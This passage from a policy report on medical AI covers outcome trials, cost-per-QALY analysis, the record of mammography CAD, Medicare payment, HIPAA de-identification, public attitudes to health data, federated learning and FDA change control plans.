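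Access to an accurate model does not automatically make a doctor accurate either. In a trial of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model scored 92% on its own, according to Sánchez. Current models are much stronger, but a better model alone would not fix this problem, because the doctors were already failing to benefit from one that outperformed them.

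The opposite problem is following bad advice. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the software made a wrong suggestion, and another in which training in AI did not protect doctors from being misled. There is also some evidence that doctors lose skill after using the software. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Randomised trials have found that the software increases detection while it is running, but the two that Sánchez describes did not measure whether fewer people developed bowel cancer or died of it.

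### Why trials are rare and when they are worth the cost

Most companies do not need an outcome trial to sell their software, because the 510(k) route rarely requires one. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance much more than proof of benefit, and that trials are expensive and bring little immediate return. Running a trial at several hospitals also involves connecting the software to different record systems and training staff at each one.

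New versions of software often come out before trials of the old ones finish. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* has since compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Penda's trial took only 14 months from first patient to publication, but GPT-4o was out of date by then. A result for an old version still shows whether a way of using the software can help patients, but it is less useful if a new version sends many more alerts or makes different kinds of mistakes.

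Developers can also reply that randomised trials are disproportionate to the risk of many tools. This argument is strong when the software measures a heart chamber or sharpens a scan, because a clinician can check the result and any effect on survival would be tiny. Suppose 1% of patients die and a tool would prevent one death per 10,000 patients. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect would need about 31 million people, so requiring one would effectively ban the tool.

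Some tools also need less proof because doctors already know that acting on the result helps. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which ECG alerts for heart attacks cut the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes among emergency department patients. Earlier treatment of such heart attacks is known to save lives, so it is reasonable to infer a benefit without counting deaths. The same reasoning supports software that detects diabetic eye disease, as long as patients with a positive result get treatment.

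The argument is much weaker for software that alerts clinicians to patients in danger. Before the trial, the kidney alert would have looked low-risk to almost anyone, because its rule was simple, its message was accurate and the doctor remained in charge. Hospitals can also test such tools fairly cheaply by randomising wards or clinicians and counting deaths from records they already keep.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies test AI devices on existing data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then complete an outcome trial of at least 2,000. That final minimum is too small to detect many of the effects that matter. If the Taiwanese ECG trial had enrolled 2,000 patients, the same death rates would have produced about 36 deaths with the alert and 43 without it. A trial of that size would have had only about a one in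 eight chance of detecting the difference, so a company could easily have reported no effect from an alert that saves lives.

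## What the software costs and who pays for it

Even if a trial shows that an alert saves lives, the alert may not be worth its price, because a hospital might save more lives by spending the same money on nurses. The FDA weighs a device's medical benefit against its medical risk, while insurers, hospitals and, in some countries, public assessment bodies judge whether the benefit is worth the money. The AI100 panel did not separate these two judgments when it blamed slow approval partly on poor understanding of "cost/benefit tradeoffs".

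Under the federal regulation on device safety, the FDA weighs a device's probable health benefits against its probable risks. The regulation does not mention price, and the FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests does not include it among the main factors. Doubts about value for money therefore give the agency no reason to take longer over an application, but they can keep an authorised product out of use for years.

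In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it brings, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold when deciding what to cover.

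### A worked example

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients with a tool that costs $25 per patient, or $250,000 in all. The tool finds 40 cases that doctors would otherwise have missed. Each early diagnosis saves $3,000 in later treatment and gains the patient 0.1 QALYs, or about five weeks in full health.

- The savings are 40 × $3,000 = $120,000.
- The net cost is $250,000 − $120,000 = $130,000.
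- The health gain is 40 × 0.1 = 4 QALYs.
- The cost per QALY is $130,000/4 = $32,500.

American analysts often use thresholds between $50,000 and $150,000 per QALY, so the tool looks like good value. If it finds only 20 extra cases, the cost per QALY nearly triples to $95,000, because the savings and the health gain both halve while the screening bill stays the same. Other changes matter too:

| Change to the original example | Net cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
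|---|---|---|---|
| None | $130,000 | 4 | $32,500 |
| 20 extra cases instead of 40 | $190,000 | 2 | $95,000 |
| Each case gains 0.05 QALYs | $130,000 | 2 | $65,000 |
| 300 extra false alarms, each costing $400 to investigate | $250,000 | 4 | $62,500 |
| The same false alarms, plus $100,000 for integration and monitoring | $350,000 | 4 | $87,500 |
| The tool costs $10 per patient | −$20,000 | 4 | Saves money |

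Overdiagnosis has much the same effect as finding fewer cases. If half of the 40 patients had a disease that would never have harmed them, finding it in those 20 saves no money and adds no QALYs. The cost per QALY is then again $95,000, before counting the cost and harm of treating those 20 patients.

Even a fairly large study can leave it unclear whether the tool is cost-effective. Suppose researchers screen 10,000 patients with the tool and 10,000 without it, and find 140 cases with it and 100 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 extra cases to about 70. The tool costs under $6,000 per QALY if it finds 70 extra cases, but $220,000 per QALY if it finds 10.

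The result also depends on the price, which the company can change. Running software on one more patient costs its maker very little, so the price need not reflect the cost of production. In the original example, the tool pays for itself at any price up to $12 per patient. An insurer willing to pay $100,000 per QALY could accept a price of up to $52, and at that price nearly all the value would go to the company.

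### What published evaluations find

Most published evaluations are favourable. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* is a systematic review of 48 economic evaluations of AI that tailors care to the individual patient. Of these, 31 calculated costs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In 89% of the main analyses, the AI either saved money or was cost-effective. The least favourable result was $129,174 per QALY.

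The gains behind these results are small. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 QALYs per patient, or about nine hours to a week in full health. The middle half of the cost estimates ranged from a saving of $259 per patient to an extra cost of $28. Leaving out even a small cost can therefore change the conclusion. Including an overlooked $50 per patient adds $50,000 to the cost per QALY when the gain is 0.001 QALYs, but less than $3,000 when it is 0.019.

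El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, examined 19 studies of clinical AI and found that many did not fully report indirect costs or spending on infrastructure. They concluded that the reported economic benefits may be overstated. They also criticised models that treat the software as unchanging, because these may exaggerate its benefits. Such models could also understate the benefits if later versions are better, or overstate them if changes in patients or medical practice make an old version worse.

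A more serious weakness is how evaluations estimate the health gains. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* found that most of the tools it reviewed were reported as cost-effective, but that many of the evaluations relied on modelling assumptions, expert opinion or limited data from actual use. A typical model multiplies the software's accuracy from one study by the benefit of earlier treatment from another. This assumes that clinicians act on the output and that acting helps, which trials often fail to confirm. At Penda's Kenyan clinics, for example, clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts that researchers examined, so multiplying accuracy by the benefit of treatment would overstate the value of such a tool.

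The 89% figure is therefore better evidence that AI could be good value under plausible assumptions than that hospitals are getting good value now. The precision medicine review itself found signs of systematic optimism, and its results varied with modelling choices and features of the health system. Measuring costs and outcomes in a randomised trial would be more convincing, but few trials run long enough to measure most of the QALYs.

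### Computer-aided detection for mammography

The United States has paid for diagnostic software on a large scale before knowing whether it helped. In June 1998 the FDA granted premarket approval to ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again.

Early results were encouraging. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran the software on old mammograms from women whose cancer was found only later. It marked 77% of the missed cancers that a panel of radiologists thought deserved follow-up. But the study could not show whether a radiologist in a busy clinic would notice the right marks and dismiss the wrong ones.

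A law Congress passed in 2000 led Medicare to pay extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) from 2001. By 2016, about 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had it, according to *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (Keen and colleagues, 2018).

In the first large study of ordinary use, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

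These were early systems, mostly used with film, and radiologists may have needed time to get used to them. Lehman and colleagues (2015) tested that explanation in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
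| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither study was randomised, so facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. However, Lehman and colleagues also studied radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, and found that these radiologists missed more cancers when they used it.

CAD may have been more useful where it saved the work of a second reader. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reported a British trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests. In the United States, single reading was already the norm, so insurers were paying for CAD on top of the usual service.

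In 2017, the billing codes for mammography changed to include CAD in the price of the examination, ten years after the first large study found no clear gain from it. By then, nearly every facility had the software, which made it harder to find a comparison group.

Current mammography software is far more capable than CAD, and MASAI found more cancers with AI than with standard reading, so CAD's record does not show that current software fails. But strict authorisation and wide adoption are poor evidence of benefit to patients, as the experience with CAD shows. A hospital paid for each use earns the fee whether or not the software makes the radiologist's readings more accurate.

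### How Medicare pays for authorised software

FDA authorisation does not guarantee payment. According to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), the United States has no standard way to pay for medical AI. A hospital's payment depends on where it treats the patient.

Medicare generally pays hospitals a fixed amount per inpatient stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The hospital has to buy software out of that sum, so it has a reason to choose products that shorten stays or save staff time. Some new technologies qualify for a temporary add-on payment. In August 2026, Aidoc announced that its software for sorting CT scans of the body by urgency would receive one, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

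To set an add-on payment, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, needs to know what the technology costs per patient. That is hard to calculate when hospitals buy software by subscription. A hospital that pays $120,000 a year spends $120 per patient if it uses the software on 1,000 patients and $12 if it uses it on 10,000. *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, from the American College of Radiology, reports that CMS asked for advice on how to calculate this cost, including whether to update it each year as the number of subscribers changes.

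A Medicare add-on payment normally requires evidence that the technology is new and a substantial clinical improvement. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) describes an FDA pathway for breakthrough devices that was previously accepted in place of this evidence. The FDA grants breakthrough status on a device's promise, often before the main trial, so Medicare could pay extra for a clinical improvement that nobody had yet demonstrated. In July 2026 CMS proposed ending a similar shortcut for outpatient payments, for applications from 1 October, according to the California Hospital Association (2026).

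Outpatient payment is changing faster. Medicare groups outpatient services by clinical similarity and by the resources they use, such as staff time, equipment and rooms. Software fits this system badly because most of its cost is in developing the algorithm. In July 2026 CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service" with 36 billing codes (Auble, 2026, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). Of these, 21 would move temporarily into payment groups for new technology, at about the same rates as before. The list includes software that reads retinal photographs, estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans or assesses risk from an ECG (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026, *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule*).

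The proposed rates would mostly carry forward what Medicare already paid while CMS collected data for a permanent method, and were not based on how much each tool improves health. CMS was worried about "per-click" fees, which hospitals pay the software company each time they use a product. If Medicare's payment exceeds the fee, the hospital and the company both earn more by running the software on more patients, including patients who are unlikely to benefit. CMS asked whether it should reduce payment when a hospital bills for several algorithms on one claim. In November Medicare recognised the new category in a payment rule, but Bettelheim reports that officials were still working out how to value some AI services.

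Insurers may also keep paying the same amount when software saves labour. Medicare bases many of its rates partly on the time a doctor spends. If software halves that time and the rate stays the same, the provider keeps all of the saving. An evaluation that counts the saved hours as a benefit could therefore be accurate for the health system as a whole but overstate the insurer's savings.

### How payment shapes what companies study

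FDA clearance leads to payment less often than Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest. They argue that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes, which gives companies a reason to seek clearance and then stop. But the proposed outpatient list had 36 codes, while the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by early December 2025. The comparison is rough, since one code can cover several devices, some devices are new versions of earlier ones, and many are scanners. Even so, lack of payment seems to be at least as common for companies as easy payment.

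Their argument is stronger for software that does get a separate fee. Once a company earns money from each use, a good result in a trial of patient outcomes may raise sales somewhat, but a bad one could end them. The company has much more reason to run the trial if it cannot get paid without it.

Companies that receive no separate fee for their software have to persuade hospitals to pay for it from their own budgets. They can do this by showing that the software saves time or brings in more patients, neither of which requires a study of survival. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that Bettelheim cites, found that limited payment for clinical AI has led health systems to favour administrative tools, because the financial return is more reliable. Refusing to pay may therefore steer companies away from clinical products, and it does not automatically produce better clinical evidence.

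Paying only after an outcome trial would also favour large companies, because a small one may need income from its product to afford the trial. A temporary payment that ends unless the company produces good evidence would provide that income and set a deadline for the evidence. Germany's provisional listing of health apps works roughly this way. Medicare's ACCESS programme ties part of its payments for chronic care to patients' results. In November 2026 CMS published a plan to extend payment for outcomes to AI used in prevention, screening and the management of chronic disease. Paying by results will be hardest for screening, since a fall in cancer deaths can take a decade to appear and few versions of the software will last that long.

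## How privacy law and public concern limit the evidence

Medicare can pay for results only if someone finds out what happened to each patient. Trials and safety checks need the same information, which is in medical records that may be spread over several hospitals. The main U.S. law on who may see those records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The AI100 panel blamed HIPAA for keeping patient data from applications that could use it.

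An invented patient helps show what the law does. A 91-year-old woman lives in a small town in Vermont. On 3 March 2026 a hospital scans her head, and its stroke software raises no alarm. On 20 March a different hospital treats her for a stroke. The software's developer wants to find out whether its product missed an early sign and to use the scan to train the next version.

### How a record can leave the hospital

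HIPAA binds health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, providers that bill electronically, and the companies that handle identifiable patient information for them, called business associates. A hospital can use the woman's record without her permission to treat her, to get paid and to run its own operations, including checking the quality of care. So it can study its own software's mistakes, and it can hire the developer to help. But the developer may then use the record only as the contract allows. It needs authority in that contract even to remove the identifiers on the hospital's behalf, according to the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

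The law also allows a hospital to send identifiable information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product, without the patient's permission, to report harm or support monitoring after release. This product safety exception covers the stroke software but not decision support that Congress removed from the device definition. The exception does not require hospitals to share data for monitoring.

HHS's *Research* sets out separate routes for using patient records in research. The patient can sign an authorisation, which need not have an expiry date. Alternatively, an ethics or privacy board can waive that requirement if the risk to privacy is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and it could not practicably go ahead without the identifiable information. For the risk to count as minimal, the study needs plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early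 as possible, and a written promise not to reuse the data. A researcher can also look through records on site to plan a study, but cannot take any identifiable information away.

To create a limited data set, a hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and most other direct identifiers. Dates, towns and ZIP codes can stay, according to d3rx's *HIPAA Limited Data Set (45 CFR 164.514(e))*. Hospitals can share such data only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone.

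### What de-identification removes

Once a hospital has de-identified a record, HIPAA no longer restricts what anyone does with it. The hospital can give or sell the record to a developer without any agreement about its use, which makes de-identified data attractive to companies. A hospital can de-identify a record in two ways.

The Safe Harbor method requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. For the woman in Vermont, every date is reduced to its year, so the scan and the stroke are both dated "2026" and the dates no longer show which came first. Her age becomes "90 or older". The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay only if they cover more than 20,000 people. If hers begins with 059, one of 17 prefixes that HHS lists as too small, those digits become 000.

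Safe Harbor also requires removing her record numbers. Each hospital may add a code, but it can't derive the code from her personal details, so the two hospitals' codes won't match. In the combined data she looks like two people, one with a clear scan and one with a stroke, so the developer would count the software's possible mistake as a correct result.

Alternatively, an expert can find that the risk of someone identifying the patient is "very small". HHS sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular qualification, though it can ask to see the expert's analysis. The risk depends heavily on how detailed the data are. According to the guidance, birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code together are unique for about 0.04% of US residents (roughly 136,000 people in a population of 340 million), while full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half.

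An expert can therefore approve data that keep more of what a developer needs. Two hospitals could use the same secret formula to turn the woman's name and birth date into the same code, as long as nobody gave the developer the key. They could also shift all her dates by the same random number of days, which would preserve the 17 days between scan and stroke but hide the actual dates. If the developer released a new version on 10 March, however, it could not tell from the shifted dates which version read a scan. The hospital would have to have recorded the version number.

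| Route | Condition | What the developer can see about the woman | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | She signs | Whatever she agrees to | Patients who do not sign |
| Board waiver | Three criteria | What the board finds necessary | Little, within the approved study |
| Limited data set | Data use agreement | 3 March, 20 March, age 91, town | A way to match her two records |
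| Expert's finding | "Very small" risk | Depends on the expert | Often true dates or exact location |
| Safe Harbor | 18 identifiers removed | 2026, "90 or older", Vermont | Order of events, location, matching |

Identifiers are harder to remove from doctors' notes than from tables, because they can be anywhere in the text. They can also be ambiguous. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio. The accuracy of automatic tools varies a lot from one hospital to another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another, while tools based on dictionaries found 97%. Language models may do better, but they can also change clinically relevant facts while removing identifiers (*Not What the Doctor Ordered*, 2025), so a developer could end up training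 a model on false medical histories.

### Apps and chatbots outside HIPAA

Whether HIPAA protects health data depends on which organisation holds it. A glucose reading in a clinic's records is protected. If the patient copies it into a general chatbot, HIPAA usually does not apply to that copy, because the chatbot's maker is neither a provider nor working for one. But if a clinic supplies UpDoc to its patients, the company probably handles their readings as a business associate, which is bound by HIPAA.

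*AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, from the policy organisation Texas 2036, says that no comprehensive framework governs how AI tools store, use or protect personal health data. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that break their privacy promises, and some states, such as Washington, have their own health data laws. Some companies have said they will not train models on conversations with their health products, but a company can usually change such a policy.

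The gap matters to hospitals too, because doctors can paste records into tools that their employer has no contract with. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that an American healthcare organisation blocked a decision support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records. Leaving out a patient's name may not be enough to hide their identity, because each further detail in a conversation reduces the number of patients who fit the description. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after a standard measure, under which a record is k-anonymous if at least k people match it.

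### What the public is worried about

Surveys often treat worry about privacy and distrust of AI as a single attitude. Better security may reassure someone who fears a data leak, but it would not reassure someone who expects a wrong diagnosis.

The best evidence that trust in AI health information and concern about privacy are separate attitudes comes from a poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF, a health policy research organisation, conducted between 24 February and 2 March (KFF, 2026). It found that 77% were at least somewhat worried about the privacy of medical details that people share with AI tools. People who used AI for health information were about as likely to be concerned as everyone else. But 69% of those who had used it for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

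People also share medical information with AI despite worrying about privacy. Of the adults who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) may only appear to contradict this. It surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June and asked the 1,306 who used chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Only 25% were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, but 42% were "somewhat comfortable", and someone who is somewhat comfortable can easily also be somewhat concerned. Headline figures therefore depend heavily on whether that middle answer is counted as comfort or concern.

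Pew also asked about AI in people's own care, where the main complaint was a lack of information and control. The questions about scans and appointments went to 1,737 of the respondents, and the others in the table went to everyone:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How important is it that a provider tells you if they are using AI in your care? | 72% extremely or very important |
| Should they tell you if AI analyses your scans? | 81% yes |
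| Should they tell you if AI schedules your appointment? | 56% yes |
| Are you comfortable with how much say you have, or would you like more? | 63% want more, 21% comfortable |
| Has any provider ever used AI in your care? | 16% yes, 37% no, 46% not sure |

SSRS polled 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre between 16 and 20 January 2026 and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The question did not mention privacy, so the fall is not evidence of growing concern about data.

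People's willingness to share health records for research depends more on who receives the data than on their general attitude to sharing. *Sharing health data for research purposes* reports a telephone survey of 1,308 people in Germany in June 2022, in which 91% would share anonymised data with German universities but only 30% with pharmaceutical companies. An American survey that the software company Qlik commissioned in 2025 found 40% willing to share health data for corporate AI development, according to Medical Economics' *Patients trust doctors, not AI, with their medical data* (2025). *Health data sharing in Germany* suggests that positive wording and online samples have inflated some high estimates of willingness to share.

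People disagree about how often researchers should ask for consent. Among 1,510 British respondents in *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, 39% thought one consent at the start was enough, 42% wanted to be asked every time, and 5% saw no need to be asked at all. Most of the respondents already took part in long-running studies, so the general public may be less willing.

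### Disputes that changed policy

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury, and used the records to test whether the app was safe before doctors relied on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. The trust had not properly told patients about this use of their records, and it had not shown that the test needed so many.

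The regulator did not fine the trust or stop it from using Streams. It required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The case shows that protecting privacy can conflict with testing for safety, because the unlawful use of records was itself a safety check. But the ruling did not rule out a test that used fewer records, or one that patients knew about.

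England's care.data programme failed on a larger scale. The programme, announced in 2013, would have copied coded records from family doctors into a central database for planning and research unless patients opted out. The National Health Service (NHS) sent a leaflet in early 2014 that many people did not remember receiving, and critics objected that companies might get the data. NHS England paused the programme that February, and the government closed it in July 2016, when a review by the national data guardian, Fiona Caldicott, proposed a clearer opt-out. A national opt-out began in 2018. An attempt to collect family doctors' records in 2021 also stalled after public objections.

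In April 2026, de-identified data from participants in UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale online. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the main failure was unauthorised movement of the data after researchers had received it, so checking applicants beforehand is not enough. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank would reopen access in stages, vet researchers and institutions more strictly, and do more to detect and punish misuse. The breach therefore also affected access for researchers who had followed the rules.

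American disputes have so far gone mainly through the courts and internal investigations. In November 2026 a class action accused Dayton Children's Hospital of letting Abridge, whose software records and transcribes appointments, take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products (*Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin, 2026). The same month, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reported an incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York.

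### Does privacy law block innovation?

The AI100 panel's example of a drug-interaction app that cannot get information from patient records is now out of date. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records, which they can pass to any app. Healthcare Dive reports that health chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon typically let users connect their medical records. HIPAA normally stops protecting the data once they reach the app, and this gap now looks more worrying than the law's barrier to access.

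HIPAA also has not prevented companies from training the software behind the FDA's 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology. Scans suit de-identification fairly well, because a chest X-ray with a radiologist's reading attached is useful for training even without a date, town or name. But finding out whether the patient was alive a year later requires dates and often records from elsewhere. Privacy rules may therefore be one reason accuracy studies are much more common than outcome trials, though the cost of trials and the lack of any requirement for them probably matter more.

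AI100 made a stronger point about combining data, saying that health regulations "preclude easy federation of data across institutions", so that only very large organisations such as the insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente could attempt some problems. The regulations do make pooling records harder, but "preclude" is too strong, since waivers and limited data sets both allow hospitals to do it. HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* confirms that a hospital may reasonably rely on a researcher's documentation of a waiver. Some of the difficulty comes from hospitals themselves. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* says that institutional policies and data use agreements often bar researchers from sending notes to outside language models.

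The clearest harm to evidence comes from asking every patient for consent. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused health records. On average, 84% of patients agreed when they had to opt in, while 97% remained included in the one study that used only opt-out. The gap was much larger in the single study that tried both methods, with Australian parents and their children's vaccination data, where participation was 21% with opt-in and 96% with opt-out. People who opted in tended to have more education and higher incomes, and were more often male.

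A larger sample does not remove this bias. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cases among richer patients and 70% among poorer ones, and each group has half of the cases, so the tool's true sensitivity is 80%. If 60% of the richer patients and 30% of the poorer ones consent, the study will measure a sensitivity of (0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%)/0.9, or about 83%, however many hospitals take part. The study can also end up with too few of the patients who most need a safety check. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial of recruitment methods for a study of angina in which 38% of the opt-in group attended, compared with 50% of the opt-out group, who were in poorer health. It also cites a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on consent but reached only 50.6% of patients.

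None of this shows how many months privacy law adds to a product's development, which anyone claiming delay would need to show. HIPAA already lets a board waive authorisation when asking everyone for it is impracticable.

Patients can also be identified from records released without names. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching such records to a voter list. Data released under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule no longer include the details that made this easy, and the 0.04% figure suggests that the basic demographics that remain identify few people. But that estimate ignores diagnoses, and a rare disease or an unusual series of operations may identify someone even when age and ZIP code do not.

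The British campaign group medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) also makes a practical case that strict rules help research: "The rules are what make the research trustworthy". The collapse of care.data partly supports this, because the programme had weak public support and produced no evidence. On balance, the panel was right that privacy law makes it harder to follow patients across hospitals, but its suggestion that the law keeps data from AI developers in general is wrong, at least by now.

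### Analysis without pooling the records

Federated analysis is meant to avoid the trade-off by running the calculation at each hospital, so the data stay there. For a simple safety check, hospitals need to share only counts. If the software found 80 of 100 strokes at one hospital, 45 of 60 at a second and 10 of 40 at a third, its overall sensitivity is 135/200, or 67.5%. The separate counts also show that something is wrong at the third hospital.

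Training a model takes more steps. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back the model's adjusted settings, called weights. A coordinator averages them, usually in proportion to the number of patients, and sends the result to the hospitals for another round. If a hospital with 9,000 patients gets 0.50 for one weight and a hospital with 1,000 gets 0.70, the average is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52. The small hospital's patients have little effect on the model, so the model may fit them poorly.

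The updates can also leak information about the patients. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* tested this on public reports with most direct identifiers removed, and recovered clinical terms such as diagnoses, procedures and medicines. The terms did not name anyone, but an unusual combination could help to identify a patient. Adding random noise to the updates reduces the leak but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

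Federated analysis also does not solve the problem of the woman in Vermont. Her scan is only at the first hospital, and the record of her stroke is only at the second. Unless the hospitals match her records, each can report only what its own records show, and the software's possible mistake again goes uncounted.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes, including research and the training and testing of algorithms for medical devices. Applicants will need a permit from a national health data access body. They will analyse the data inside a secure computing environment and can take out only results that do not identify anyone. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to set insurance terms.

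This could reduce consent bias, because patients will be included unless they opt out. At present, as de Man and colleagues explain, EU countries apply the research exemption from consent differently, and the Dutch code of conduct treats consent as the normal basis for releasing records. The secure environment also addresses part of the UK Biobank problem, because researchers who never receive a copy of the data have less data to sell. Inoue and Viberg Johansson still want institutions to be accountable for how researchers use data once those researchers have access. Most of the rules on reuse do not apply until March 2029, so developers will have to wait.

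## Approving planned changes in advance

A developer can use new patient data to improve its software, but may then need the FDA's permission to sell the improved version. A device cleared through 510(k) needs a new application after any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or after a major change in its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. For smaller changes, the company usually only keeps a record.

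Some companies may decide that improving a model isn't worth another application. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) point out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that an application takes money and effort, and that asking to update a product can suggest that the current version is deficient. If the FDA then refuses or takes a long time, the company has to keep selling the version it wanted to replace.

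Leaving a model unchanged also has risks. It may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change and different patients arrive, which is called drift. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European device law, explains that updates can compensate for drift, but the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead companies to sell a model that never changes.

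A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one the FDA authorised with the insulin app UpDoc, is meant to solve this problem. In the plan, the company describes a future change and the test it must pass. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. The FDA approves the test in advance but does not review the result before release.

### From a discussion paper to a law

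In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance. All the AI devices it had authorised by then used locked algorithms. A company's plan would have had one part on the types of change it expected to make and another on how it would make and check them. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the company would have had to restart the approval process if the device's intended use changed.

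The FDA accepted some plans before it had explicit authority, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Congress provided that authority on 29 December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, which isn't limited to AI, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended after a change.

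Section 515C also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread through chains of 510(k) clearances. Another company using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, not one changed later under the plan. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

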